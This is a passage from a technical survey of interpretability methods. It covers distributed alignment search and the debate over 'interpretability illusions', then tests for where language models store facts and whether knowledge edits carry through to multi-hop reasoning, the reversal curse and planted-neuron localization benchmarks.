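| DAS with a simple non-linear step in training | 89 | 79 | 79 |

For country, the improvement from 64 to 79 per cent moves the score from 28 to 58 per cent of the way between a useless swap and a perfect one. This is progress, but about a fifth of the predictions still fail at the best layer. The newer method's average score over all layers was 70 per cent.

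The benchmark also shows that a plausible causal model can fail the test. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry the one. The results for Gemma-2 2B were at chance, and DAS reached only 65 per cent at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The models may not carry the one at all, or the search may have missed the carry because the models represent it in a way that linear directions can't capture.

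### Directions that switch on a dormant pathway

In the two-neuron example, the second neuron was inactive for both countries, but the swap activated it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can succeed in this way at a site that plays no part in the normal answer.

The simplest case is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged. An input $x$ produces the activity $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

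With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit gives the activity (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. But swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0), which excludes the third unit, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The disconnected unit's activity differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers that difference to the dormant unit.

This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of an MLP layer turns the activity of 3,072 neurons into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that activity have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find the direction that records which name comes first in the name-copying task described earlier. They measured how much each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100 per cent means the wrong name is ahead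 on average.

| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at the site | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream the three swaps agree fairly well. In the MLP layer most of the effect depended on activity that the next matrix ignores, and swapping everything slightly strengthened the right answer. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" refers only to the attention heads that copy the name.)

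Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern for facts. In GPT-2 XL, they trained a direction in an MLP layer to make "The Eiffel Tower is in" end with "Rome" by swapping in activity from "The Colosseum is in". The swap worked, but the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction disconnected from the layer's output, and swapping the layer's whole activity did almost nothing.

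They also connect this to weight edits. Suppose an experimenter removes the part of an MLP layer's neuron activity $a$ that lies along a direction $v$. The output of the second matrix $W$ is then

$$W\big(a - (v \cdot a)\,v\big) = (W - Wvv^T)\,a$$

Intervening on one direction has exactly the same effect as a rank-one change to the weights. Makelov and colleagues looked for the intervention on activations that best matched individual ROME edits. If the intervention's vector $v$ could have any length, the match was often good across a wide range of middle layers. When they removed the disconnected part of $v$, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by opening a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer held the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing did not place them.

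### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as a normal part of how networks represent things, because activity that varies with the input will usually vary along at least one dimension that the next matrix ignores.

Wu and colleagues first show that the test for disconnected parts can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit has such a part, because raising it by 2 and lowering the second unit by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With this part removed and the shortened direction left at its reduced length, the swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8. Rescaling the direction to length one gives 5 again, but removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction and rescaling also gives 5. The test therefore can't separate the two directions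 in this network, with or without rescaling, which supports their main point. It is more useful in a real MLP layer, where the second matrix responds to hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

Their second argument is that, by the usual measure, DAS failed to find anything in the MLP layer for the name-copying task. The direction there changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model normally does the task with about 92 per cent accuracy. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that a component can matter without deciding the answer alone, since three components with the same effect would together reverse it. Both points seem right, but the low success rate makes this result a weaker example of a convincing false positive than the result on facts.

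In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this fits a trivial causal model, "return the source prompt's answer", and that the direction would probably not work for other facts. The objection is fair to DAS as its designers use it, but it is less reassuring for storage claims, which are usually about one fact. France has only one capital, so testing a claim about where that fact is stored on new cases requires new phrasings and new countries to swap with.

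Claiming that a site stores a fact also implies that the model normally retrieves the fact from that site. A direction that activates a pathway the model does not normally use fails to meet this condition, whether researchers call it an illusion or a discovery.

### Alignment maps that already contain the answer

DAS can only rotate the activity and swap some of the resulting coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps between the network and the causal model. If the map were unrestricted, passing the test would provide no information, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can then be mapped to any algorithm.

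Suppose a site holds only the name of the country. A flexible enough map could include a table of capitals and use it to translate "France" into "Paris". If the experimenter then swapped "Paris" for "Rome", the map could translate "Rome" back into the activity for Italy. The site would pass the test perfectly on capital questions, even though the capitals would be stored in the experimenter's map.

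Limiting the map to linear directions prevents this sort of cheating for new countries. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this limit, researchers have no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. But a rule that is too strict would miss variables that the network represents in a more complicated way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that clearly do this, but reports no known case in a pretrained large language model. A linear limit is therefore a reasonable default for now, as long as researchers don't treat failure to find a variable as proof that it is absent.

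The same concern applies to the newest benchmark scores. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps may themselves learn the variable, and ask for further checks. The more flexible of the two new methods, which added a small MLP during training, did no better on the city task than the simple one in the table, so flexibility alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

### Two explanations with the same score

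Several explanations may pass the test even when the maps are linear. Méloux and colleagues, in a paper that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites, ask whether mechanistic interpretability is "identifiable", meaning whether the evidence can single out one explanation.

In the three-unit network, "the third unit carries the input" and "the sum of the first two units carries the input" both reach an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent, although the sites they name share no units. One might therefore doubt that a perfect score identifies the right site. Wu and colleagues accept both as descriptions of the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They add that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activity of an MLP layer with the residual stream,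 which are separate parts of the model.

Swapping both sites at once shows that they are not independent copies. A swap from 1 to 5 gives the activity (3, 2, 5) and the output 9. If each site were a separate copy of the input, or if only one of them mattered, the output would be 5. Combined swaps can therefore reveal a problem that single swaps miss, much as combined removals reveal backups.

To distinguish between rival hypotheses about one site, a researcher should name the strongest ones in advance, include questions for which they predict different answers, and report the accuracy of each hypothesis. For example, the capital and country hypotheses were equally accurate on capital questions but differed in accuracy on language questions.

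### From activity to weights

Suppose that swapping activations at some point in the residual stream changes the model's answer about France's capital but not its language, and that such swaps also work for new countries. The stream evidently carries the capital at that point, but this doesn't show which weights store it, because any earlier layer could have supplied it. Yet the residual stream is also the most trustworthy place for a swap. No information at a token can bypass it, so a swap there is less likely to depend on a dormant pathway.

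Comparing the accuracy before and after a layer helps show where the information enters. Wu and colleagues did this for the name-copying task in GPT-2 small. The direction for the order of the names had an accuracy of about 11 per cent in the input to layer 8, 48 per cent in the output of its attention layer, and 69 per cent in the residual stream after the whole block. Accuracy was close to zero in the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers, so the information evidently entered mainly through attention.

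Suppose experimenters can swap the capital represented in an MLP layer's output but not in its input, for countries outside the training set. The layer's weights are then the likely source of the link between country and capital, because an MLP layer can't copy from other tokens. The main alternative is that the capital was already in the input in a form that a linear search missed. The same result in an attention layer would not show that its weights hold the fact, since attention may only have copied the capital from another token.

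The remaining step is to intervene on the weights themselves. The following test is a proposal, as no study seems to have carried it out on facts that a language model learned in pretraining. Take the candidate key–value pairs for two facts from the same matrix and exchange their values:

$$W' = W + (v_{\text{Italy}} - v_{\text{France}})(k_{\text{France}} - k_{\text{Italy}})^T$$

In the small matrix with overlapping keys, this gives

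$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

France used to return (0.6, 1), which favours Paris by 0.4. It now returns (1, 0.6), which favours Rome by 0.4, and Italy changes in the opposite way. What should happen to other answers depends on what the pairs hold:

| What the pairs hold | France's capital | France's language | Peru's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
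| The two capitals | Rome | French | Lima |
| Labels for the two countries | Rome | Italian | Lima |
| One of two copies of each capital | Paris or Rome | French | Lima |
| Nothing about either country | Paris | French | Lima |

With 20 countries there are 190 possible exchanges, and the causal model predicts every answer after each one. A single accuracy figure would be misleading, so the answers that should change need a separate score. If the questions cover the capital and language of each country, only 2 of 40 answers should change, and an exchange that did nothing would still score 95 per cent.

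The exchange improves on an ordinary edit because both values come from the model at their original strength, so the new answers should be about as confident as the old ones. But like a ROME edit, the change could work on an empty matrix, so the evidence depends on how the experimenter found the key-value pairs. They should come from a decomposition of the original weights that wasn't trained to change these answers. The original matrix should also return a vector that promotes Paris when given the France key.

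A layer that only relays the capital would pass that last check, since its input already contains Paris. Comparing the layer's input with its output guards against this. Another safeguard is to graft the two pairs into a version of the model from before it learned either fact, as Nief and colleagues did with fine-tuned weights.

### Controls for both kinds of swap

A high score means little until the experimenter knows what the same search would score where the hypothesis is false. Four controls matter most:

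- **Held-out subjects.** The search should use some countries and the test others, as in RAVEL, where half of the names are for training and a quarter for the final test. For a claim about France alone, the search can use some partner countries and phrasings and the test can use the rest. A direction that works only for the pair it was trained on may be no more than a way of forcing one answer.
- **Restricted alignment maps.** The experimenter should fix the type of map and the number of directions beforehand. Huang and colleagues found that swapping more dimensions generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score, so a researcher who chose the number afterwards could favour either one. Multi-task DAS got its results with about 4 per cent of the dimensions.
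- **Control sites.** As with weight edits, other layers and tokens should get an equally thorough search. For the exchange of weights, the controls are pairs of similar size from the same matrix that serve unrelated facts, and similar pairs from other matrices.
- **Untrained networks.** A completely untrained model can't answer the questions, so there is nothing to swap. A more useful control puts random weights in the tested layer and leaves the rest of the model as it was. Makelov and colleagues did this in the name-copying task and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original one. The layer's training can't explain a success that random weights reproduce.

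## Whether reasoning uses the stored pair

Exchanging values can show that a key–value pair controls the answer to a direct question, such as which state Dallas is in, but a pair could pass this test without storing the whole fact. Suppose the pair only makes "Texas" more likely as the next word when a prompt asks for Dallas's state. The model would answer every direct question correctly, but the pair would not help it find the capital of that state, because later layers would not receive a representation of Texas that they could use to look up Austin.

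If the model relies on a store, changing the store should also change the conclusions that depend on it. Checking those conclusions is a harder test of a weight edit than asking about the fact directly, because methods such as ROME optimise the edit for the direct answer, not its consequences.

### Changing Texas and predicting Sacramento

"The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from Dallas to Texas and the second from Texas to Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, which the prompt never names. Suppose a decomposition has found candidate pairs in one MLP matrix for Dallas and for Oakland, a city in California. A full test would have five steps:

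1. Check that the model knows both states and both capitals, and that it answers the two-hop question without written reasoning.
2. Find where the model represents Texas while it processes the question. Copy in a representation of California from a prompt that mentions neither Oakland nor a capital. The answer should become Sacramento. If it doesn't, the question can't test the site, because there is no sign that the model answers it by way of the state.
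3. Undo that swap and give the Dallas pair Oakland's value. The model should now place Dallas in California and answer the two-hop question with Sacramento. It should still give Austin as the capital of Texas.
4. Block the site by subtracting the Dallas pair from the original weights. The model should lose both the direct answer and the two-hop answer.
5. Repeat step 3, but restore the original representation of Texas after the site. Austin should return. If Sacramento remains, the change is reaching the answer by some other route.

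The last step can be given a number. Let $L$ be the score for Sacramento minus the score for Austin. The share of the effect that the intermediate state carries is

$$\text{share carried} = \frac{L_{\text{changed}} - L_{\text{restored}}}{L_{\text{changed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

If $L$ is −4 originally, 3 after the change, and −3 once the experimenter restores Texas, the share is 6/7, or 86 per cent. The experimenter should restore the state at every later layer, because Hochman and colleagues found that the model seems to use the subject's vector from several layers when it processes later words in a prompt.

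Several explanations predict the same direct answer after step 3 but differ on the two-hop question:

| What the Dallas pair does | Dallas's state | Capital of the state containing Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies Texas to direct questions and to reasoning | California | Sacramento |
| Promotes the word "Texas" | California | Austin or California |
| Supplies Texas, but the model has memorised the two-hop answer | California | Austin |
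| Holds one of two copies, and reasoning uses the other | California | Austin |

Step 2 is there to catch the memorised answer, which should not respond to a swap of the state.

### Evidence for a hidden intermediate step

A model could answer the Dallas question without any intermediate step, because "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" and "capital". Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the step with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether describing him indirectly increased the model's internal recall of him (the first hop), and whether increasing that recall made the model rely more on its stored information about his mother (the second hop). For certain types of relation, they found signs of both hops in more than 80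 per cent of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial only for the first hop, which was also the only hop where it grew clearly with model size.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) added an explanation for some failures. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", models identified John Lennon in their early layers and looked up his wife only in later ones. By then, a model may have passed the layer that holds the second fact, so it could store both facts and still fail to combine them. The researchers tested this idea by back-patching, which copies a late activation into an earlier layer so that the model can process it again.

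Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found an internal step at which the model represents Texas and were able to manipulate that step. This comes close to step 2 of the test and is good evidence that the model can answer the question by first identifying the state.

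However, the experiment manipulated activity, so it doesn't show which weights store the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Being able to control the answer also doesn't show that the model normally relies only on Texas to reach it, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could contribute as well. And one question about a famous city can't establish how often models reason this way.

Results from 2026 suggest that the order of the hops is less regular than early studies implied. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the hop-by-hop order of layers breaks down as questions gain more hops. However, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that, in a model trained on two-hop questions, the final answer becomes more probable after a transition at layer 5. That result comes from the logit lens, which shows the words that a layer's activity would favour if it went straight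 to the output. It therefore shows only that information can be read from the layer's activity, and the paper only conjectures that the model needs the bridge entity to be represented there.

### Edits that stop at the edited fact

Two benchmarks from 2023 were the first to measure broadly whether edits reach implied facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit on average. The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the edited fact, and only test questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

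The tests covered ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into weight edits. Average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 per cent across models. The table gives GPT-2 XL's percentage of correct answers on four of the six kinds of test. The examples assume an edit that gives the singer Prince a new sibling.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences (Prince is the new sibling's sibling) | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
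| Edited fact as first hop (the profession of Prince's sibling) | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Edited fact as second hop (the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records) | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Other facts about the subject that should not change (Prince's mother) | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row makes the others harder to interpret. After a ROME edit, the model kept only 38 per cent of the facts about the subject that it should have kept. This is much worse than ROME's results on neighbouring subjects, probably because facts about one subject share a key. An edit that replaces the output for Prince's key may disturb all the model's other facts about him. The same damage could cause low scores on the two-hop questions, so those scores don't show by themselves that the edit missed the place where the fact is stored.

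Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) focused on multi-hop questions in *MQuAKE*. They built chains of two to four facts that GPT-J could recall separately, then changed one or more facts in each chain. The model got credit if it answered any of three phrasings of a question correctly. The table gives percentages for the invented edits.

| GPT-J | Chains with every single fact right | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions with written reasoning |
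|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |

On a second dataset, which covers real changes such as new heads of government, ROME and MEMIT both reduced multi-hop accuracy from 34.3 to 0.3 per cent. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods hard-code the new facts without integrating them into the model's existing knowledge.

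### A missed store or a missing chain

Hard-coding implies that the edit missed the store. The model uses the new pair to answer direct questions but still reasons from the old one, which remains in place. This is plausible because ROME can change a direct answer by editing nearly any layer. The models could also draw the right conclusions when the new fact was in the prompt. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with a sentence such as "Imagine that the mother of Prince would have been ...", LLaMA-7B scored 29 points higher on average than it did after ROME edits.

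Written reasoning had a similar effect in MQuAKE. It did not help unedited GPT-J, but it raised accuracy after ROME edits from 7.4 to 19.9 per cent. Once the model has generated the new answer, it can use that answer like any other text in its context. This result would be expected if the edited site produced the right phrase but didn't supply the hidden step.

If reasoning used a store that the edit had not changed, an edited model should tend to give the old answer when it fails a two-hop question. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures for each model and method. With ROME, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5 to 27 per cent of them. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text, or avoided the question with a word such as "unknown". Many of the edits therefore affected whatever the model used to answer, though not in the intended way.

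Alternatively, the model may never have chained these facts through one store. Before editing, GPT-J knew every fact in the MQuAKE chains but answered only 40.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Even that figure may overstate how often it combined facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) warns that a model can answer correctly without chaining facts, by relying on words that often occur together. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "the United States" because her name often appears near that country's in its training data.

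An invented edit removes the help of memorised associations, since no training text links the subject to the new final answer. Suppose GPT-J answered 10 per cent of the questions by combining facts and another 30 per cent through memorised associations. A perfect change to the store would then score only about 10 per cent, not far above ROME's 7.4, so the fall from 40.5 per cent isn't enough to determine how much of the failure the edit caused.

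RippleEdits gives this explanation some support. When ROME was used to edit GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for random facts but 5.5 per cent for facts about popular subjects. A model has probably read many of the consequences of a popular fact as separate statements, and editing one pair would not change those statements. Cohen and colleagues suggest a related reason, that popular facts have more consequences to update.

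Other experiments show that chaining can fail even without an edit. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models completely failed to combine invented facts without written reasoning if they had learned the facts by fine-tuning on separate documents. Llama 3 8B Instruct had some success when related facts appeared in the same document or in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) reports a test with all the facts in the prompt, so the models needed no stored facts. The question gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat random guessing.

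Neither explanation accounts for everything, and how much each explains probably varies between questions. The benchmarks can't show how much because they don't include a prior test of which questions the model answers through a bridge entity. A failed inference is good evidence about a site only for questions the model has been shown to answer that way.

### Early copies and late copies

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, separated the components that store a fine-tuned fact from those that use it. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B on two sets of invented facts. In the first-hop set, the model learned "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and had to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". In the second-hop set, it learned "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and had to name the mayor of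 the city that contains Sensoji temple.

Let $R$ be the log-probability of the right answer to the two-hop question in the original model. The researchers scored each MLP layer and attention head, at each token, for three roles:

- An *informative* component stores the new fact. Its score is the rise in $R$ when the experimenter gives this component its fine-tuned weights and leaves the rest of the model as it was.
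- A *downstream* component turns the stored fact into the final answer. It keeps its original weights but receives the input it would get if the earlier layers had their fine-tuned weights. Its score is the rise in $R$ when the experimenter passes on only the resulting output.
- An *upstream* component queries the store. The experimenter replaces its output with a constant and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls, once with fine-tuned weights in the later layers and once with the original ones. The score is the difference. If the loss is 1.5 with the new weights and 0.2 with the old, the score is 1.3.

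Feng and colleagues estimated these scores from gradients. For first-hop facts, the informative components were mainly early and middle MLP layers at the tokens of the person's name, and the downstream components were late MLP layers and attention heads at the last token. For second-hop facts, the early and middle MLP layers were upstream, and late MLP layers at the last token held the new information. Some late attention heads also seemed to store part of it.

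They then tested the difference directly by keeping some layers' weights fixed during fine-tuning. "Early" means the first 24 of the model's 32 layers and "late" means the last 8. The table gives the average number of wrong options that the model ranked above the right one, so zero is a perfect score.

| Question | No layers fixed | Early layers fixed | Late layers fixed | All layers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
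| First-hop set: fact | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.20 |
| First-hop set: inference | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.10 | 9.25 |
| Second-hop set: fact | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.10 |
| Second-hop set: inference | 1.80 | 0.50 | 6.60 | 9.50 |

The model answered the direct questions perfectly whether the fact was in the early or the late layers, but its inferences depended on which layers held it. An early copy can supply Tokyo in time for a later layer to look up the language, whereas a late copy leaves few layers for that lookup. The order reverses for the temple question, because the model has to identify the city before it can look up the mayor.

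Holding layers fixed forces training to store the fact in other layers, so the experiment shows what copies at different depths can do, but not how ordinary training divides a fact between them. The scores for the fully fine-tuned model suggest that both depths contribute, which agrees with the two recall routes Nief and colleagues found. But all of these facts came from fine-tuning, and the inferences appeared only at certain learning rates. The measure is also more lenient than testing whether the model produces the answer, which may help explain why Feng and colleagues found two-hop inference where *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found none. Another likely reason is that Feng and colleagues' questions combined one new fact with one the model had already learned.

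A further experiment showed that drawing an inference depends on different weights from storing the fact. Feng and colleagues assigned an animal to each city and invented two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained one model on the facts and then on their implications, and saved the weight change from the second stage. Adding that change to another model, which had learned different cities for the same people, improved the average rank of the newly implied animals from 9.13 to 1.13. With a weight change from training on the implications alone, the average rank was 8.38. A model may therefore store a fact but fail to draw a conclusion from it because it never learned how to draw that kind of conclusion. Models that saw all the implications before the facts were much worse at extending the rule to new people.

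Editing experiments show a similar effect of depth. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME at different layers of GPT-J to change one fact in each two-hop chain. They also wrote the same fact into several layers at once. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives CounterFact's score for neighbouring subjects.

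| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, edited fact first | Two-hop accuracy, edited fact second | Neighbours left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

When the edited fact came second, edits at layer 20 did better than edits at layer 5, even though they transferred much less well to rephrased direct questions (28.1 per cent compared with 79.7). The general quality of the edits therefore does not fully explain the effect of depth. This pattern did not appear in the RippleEdits results for GPT-2 XL, where ROME scored about 38 per cent whether the edited fact came first or second, so it may depend on the model or the questions.

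Storing copies in six layers, rather than in layer 5 alone, raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent. All of the gain came from questions in which the edited fact was the second of the two. The edits also did severe damage to neighbouring subjects, whose score fell to 17 per cent. He and colleagues attribute this damage to an edited signal so strong that it suppresses other information. That makes the higher accuracy poor evidence that the edits reached the model's own store.

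Other recent methods aim to also update the facts that an edit implies. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites one, ChainEdit, which uses logical rules for this. Such methods may help keep a model consistent. But if a method works out the implied facts and writes each into the weights, a good score on RippleEdits would no longer indicate that the model derives them all from one stored pair.

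Elhelo and colleagues found signs of a similar division in pretrained facts. They trained separate masks for a fact's use as the first hop and as the second hop, and the second-hop masks were the easiest to separate from the fact's other uses. Their search favoured separate components, so this is weaker evidence than the layer-freezing results.

### Facts that work in one direction

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some celebrities always appeared with the name first and others with the description first. When a prompt reversed the order, the correct completion was no more likely than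 a random one.

It is tempting to conclude that such a model never stored the fact. But a key–value pair predicts exactly this failure. Let $k$ be the key for France and $v$ the value for Paris, both of length one. The pair is $W = vk^T$, so

$$Wk = v, \qquad Wv = (k \cdot v)\,v$$

The matrix returns Paris when given France, but nothing useful when given Paris. If the two vectors are unrelated, $k \cdot v$ is close to zero, so the output is small, and whatever remains still points towards Paris. The matrix does contain the information needed to get back to France, and an experimenter could recover it by transposing the matrix, since $W^Tv = k$, but the model never performs that multiplication. To answer the reversed question, the model needs another pair, with Paris as the key.

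Training can supply that pair. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. The training objective matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM and 0 per cent for Llama, which had a different objective.

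Ordinary text states the fact that Paris is France's capital in both orders, so a pretrained model probably has a stored pair for each. If so, the model should still be able to complete "Paris is the capital of" after the pair keyed to France is removed. If it can no longer complete the fact in either order, the removed site may have a more general function, such as helping the model represent France.

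The logical tests in RippleEdits include symmetric relations. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling. The edit used Prince as its key, so it gives no reason to expect the model to answer the reverse question correctly. Failing that question is a defect in the editing method, but it doesn't show that the edit missed the place where the model stores the fact.

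### Which failures count against a claim

If a claim covers only direct questions, no failed inference can refute it. Someone who claims that the model also relies on the site when it reasons is taking a greater risk. For questions that the model demonstrably answers through the bridge entity, these results would count against that stronger claim:

- After the exchange, the model places Dallas in California but still gives Austin as the capital of its state. Reasoning must be getting Texas from elsewhere.
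- The model answers the two-hop question with "California". The pair seems to promote a word wherever it can, without supplying the state as something to reason from.
- Removing the pair destroys the direct answer but not the two-hop answer. As with any ablation, the experimenter has to check whether a dormant copy took over.
- The final answer changes to Sacramento, but restoring Texas doesn't bring back Austin. The site can control the answer, though not through the step that the claim describes.

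Other failures only narrow the claim. If the model can't answer reversed questions, the claim should specify the direction. If a pair stored in early layers works as the first hop but not the second, the claim should be limited to the first hop. A pair stored in late layers may work only as the second. A question doesn't test the site if the model couldn't answer it before the change, or answered it from a memorised association.

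Some stored facts may not support a given kind of inference. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but doesn't use to generalise in a particular task. In one example, a model learns to answer "crab" for Paris and is then tested on whether it also answers "crab" for Munich. Generalisation depended less on how well the model recalled the relevant facts than on how easily a linear classifier could read them before fine-tuning. An inert fact can still have a storage site, but a claim about that site should be limited to recall.

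A failure is much stronger evidence when the questions have been checked first. Suppose that, on unchecked questions, the predicted new answer appears 20 per cent of the time if reasoning uses the site and 2 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.98, or 0.82, and lowers a 50 per cent probability that reasoning uses the site only to 45 per cent. Suppose the rates are 90 and 5 per cent on questions that pass the check. A failure then has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or 0.11, and lowers the probability from 50 to about 10 per cent, while a success raises it from 50 to 95 per cent.

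## Tests on models whose storage site is known

The success rates in the earlier likelihood ratios were invented. Nobody knows where a pretrained model stores France's capital, so nobody can count how often a test picks the wrong site. To measure a test's errors, researchers have to calibrate it by running it on a model whose storage sites they already know. Calibration gives the hit rate, which is the share of true sites where the test comes out positive, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other sites where it does.

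Researchers can know the storage site if they freeze all but a few chosen weights in a trained model and train those on something new. Whatever the model learns must have entered through those weights. The same reasoning allowed Nief and colleagues to trace fine-tuned facts by grafting. Researchers can also control the gradients during a longer training run so that documents on one topic change only a reserved part of the network. Or they can write the facts in by hand, as in the construction from *MLPs are Hebbians*, where each fact is exactly one key–value pair.

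The planted site should have the same form as the sites the test is meant to find. A hand-built layer suits a test of parameter decomposition, because the researcher knows the right pairs. It would be an unfair test of a search for neurons, because the layer's facts share nearly all of its neurons.

### Searching for planted neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted sentences in four models and checked whether five localization methods could find them. The 156 sentences defined things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and the models had trained only on earlier text. The procedure was:

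1. Pick 1 per cent (or 0.1 per cent) of the neurons at random from all the MLP layers.
2. Train only the output weights of those neurons on one sentence, until the model can almost reproduce it from its first token.
3. Have each method name the same percentage of neurons in every layer, and count the share of planted neurons among them.
4. Start again from the original model for the next sentence.

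Two of the methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn a mask over all the neurons together, much as Elhelo and colleagues did, to find a small set that keeps the sentence predictable. Slimming allows any mask value between zero and one, while Hard Concrete pushes the values towards zero or one. A third method removes one neuron at a time and records the rise in loss. Integrated gradients adds up a neuron's gradients as its activity rises from zero to its normal level. Earlier researchers identified "knowledge neurons" for facts this way. The simplest method multiplies each neuron's activity by the length of its output weights.

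A second benchmark used text that the models had memorised in pretraining. For each of two Pythia models, the researchers collected 505 passages that the model could continue almost word for word for 48 tokens after reading the first 32. They switched off the 0.5 per cent of neurons that a method identified for a passage, in every layer but the lowest, and measured how many of that passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. In the table of results for Pythia 2.8B, the first two columns of figures show the percentage of planted neurons found, and the last two show the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

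| Method | Found, 1% planted | Found, 0.1% planted | Fall on the target passage | Fall on other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.3 | 48.5 | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 37.0 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Removing one neuron at a time | 10.6 | 16.5 | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Size of activity | 7.8 | 21.6 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

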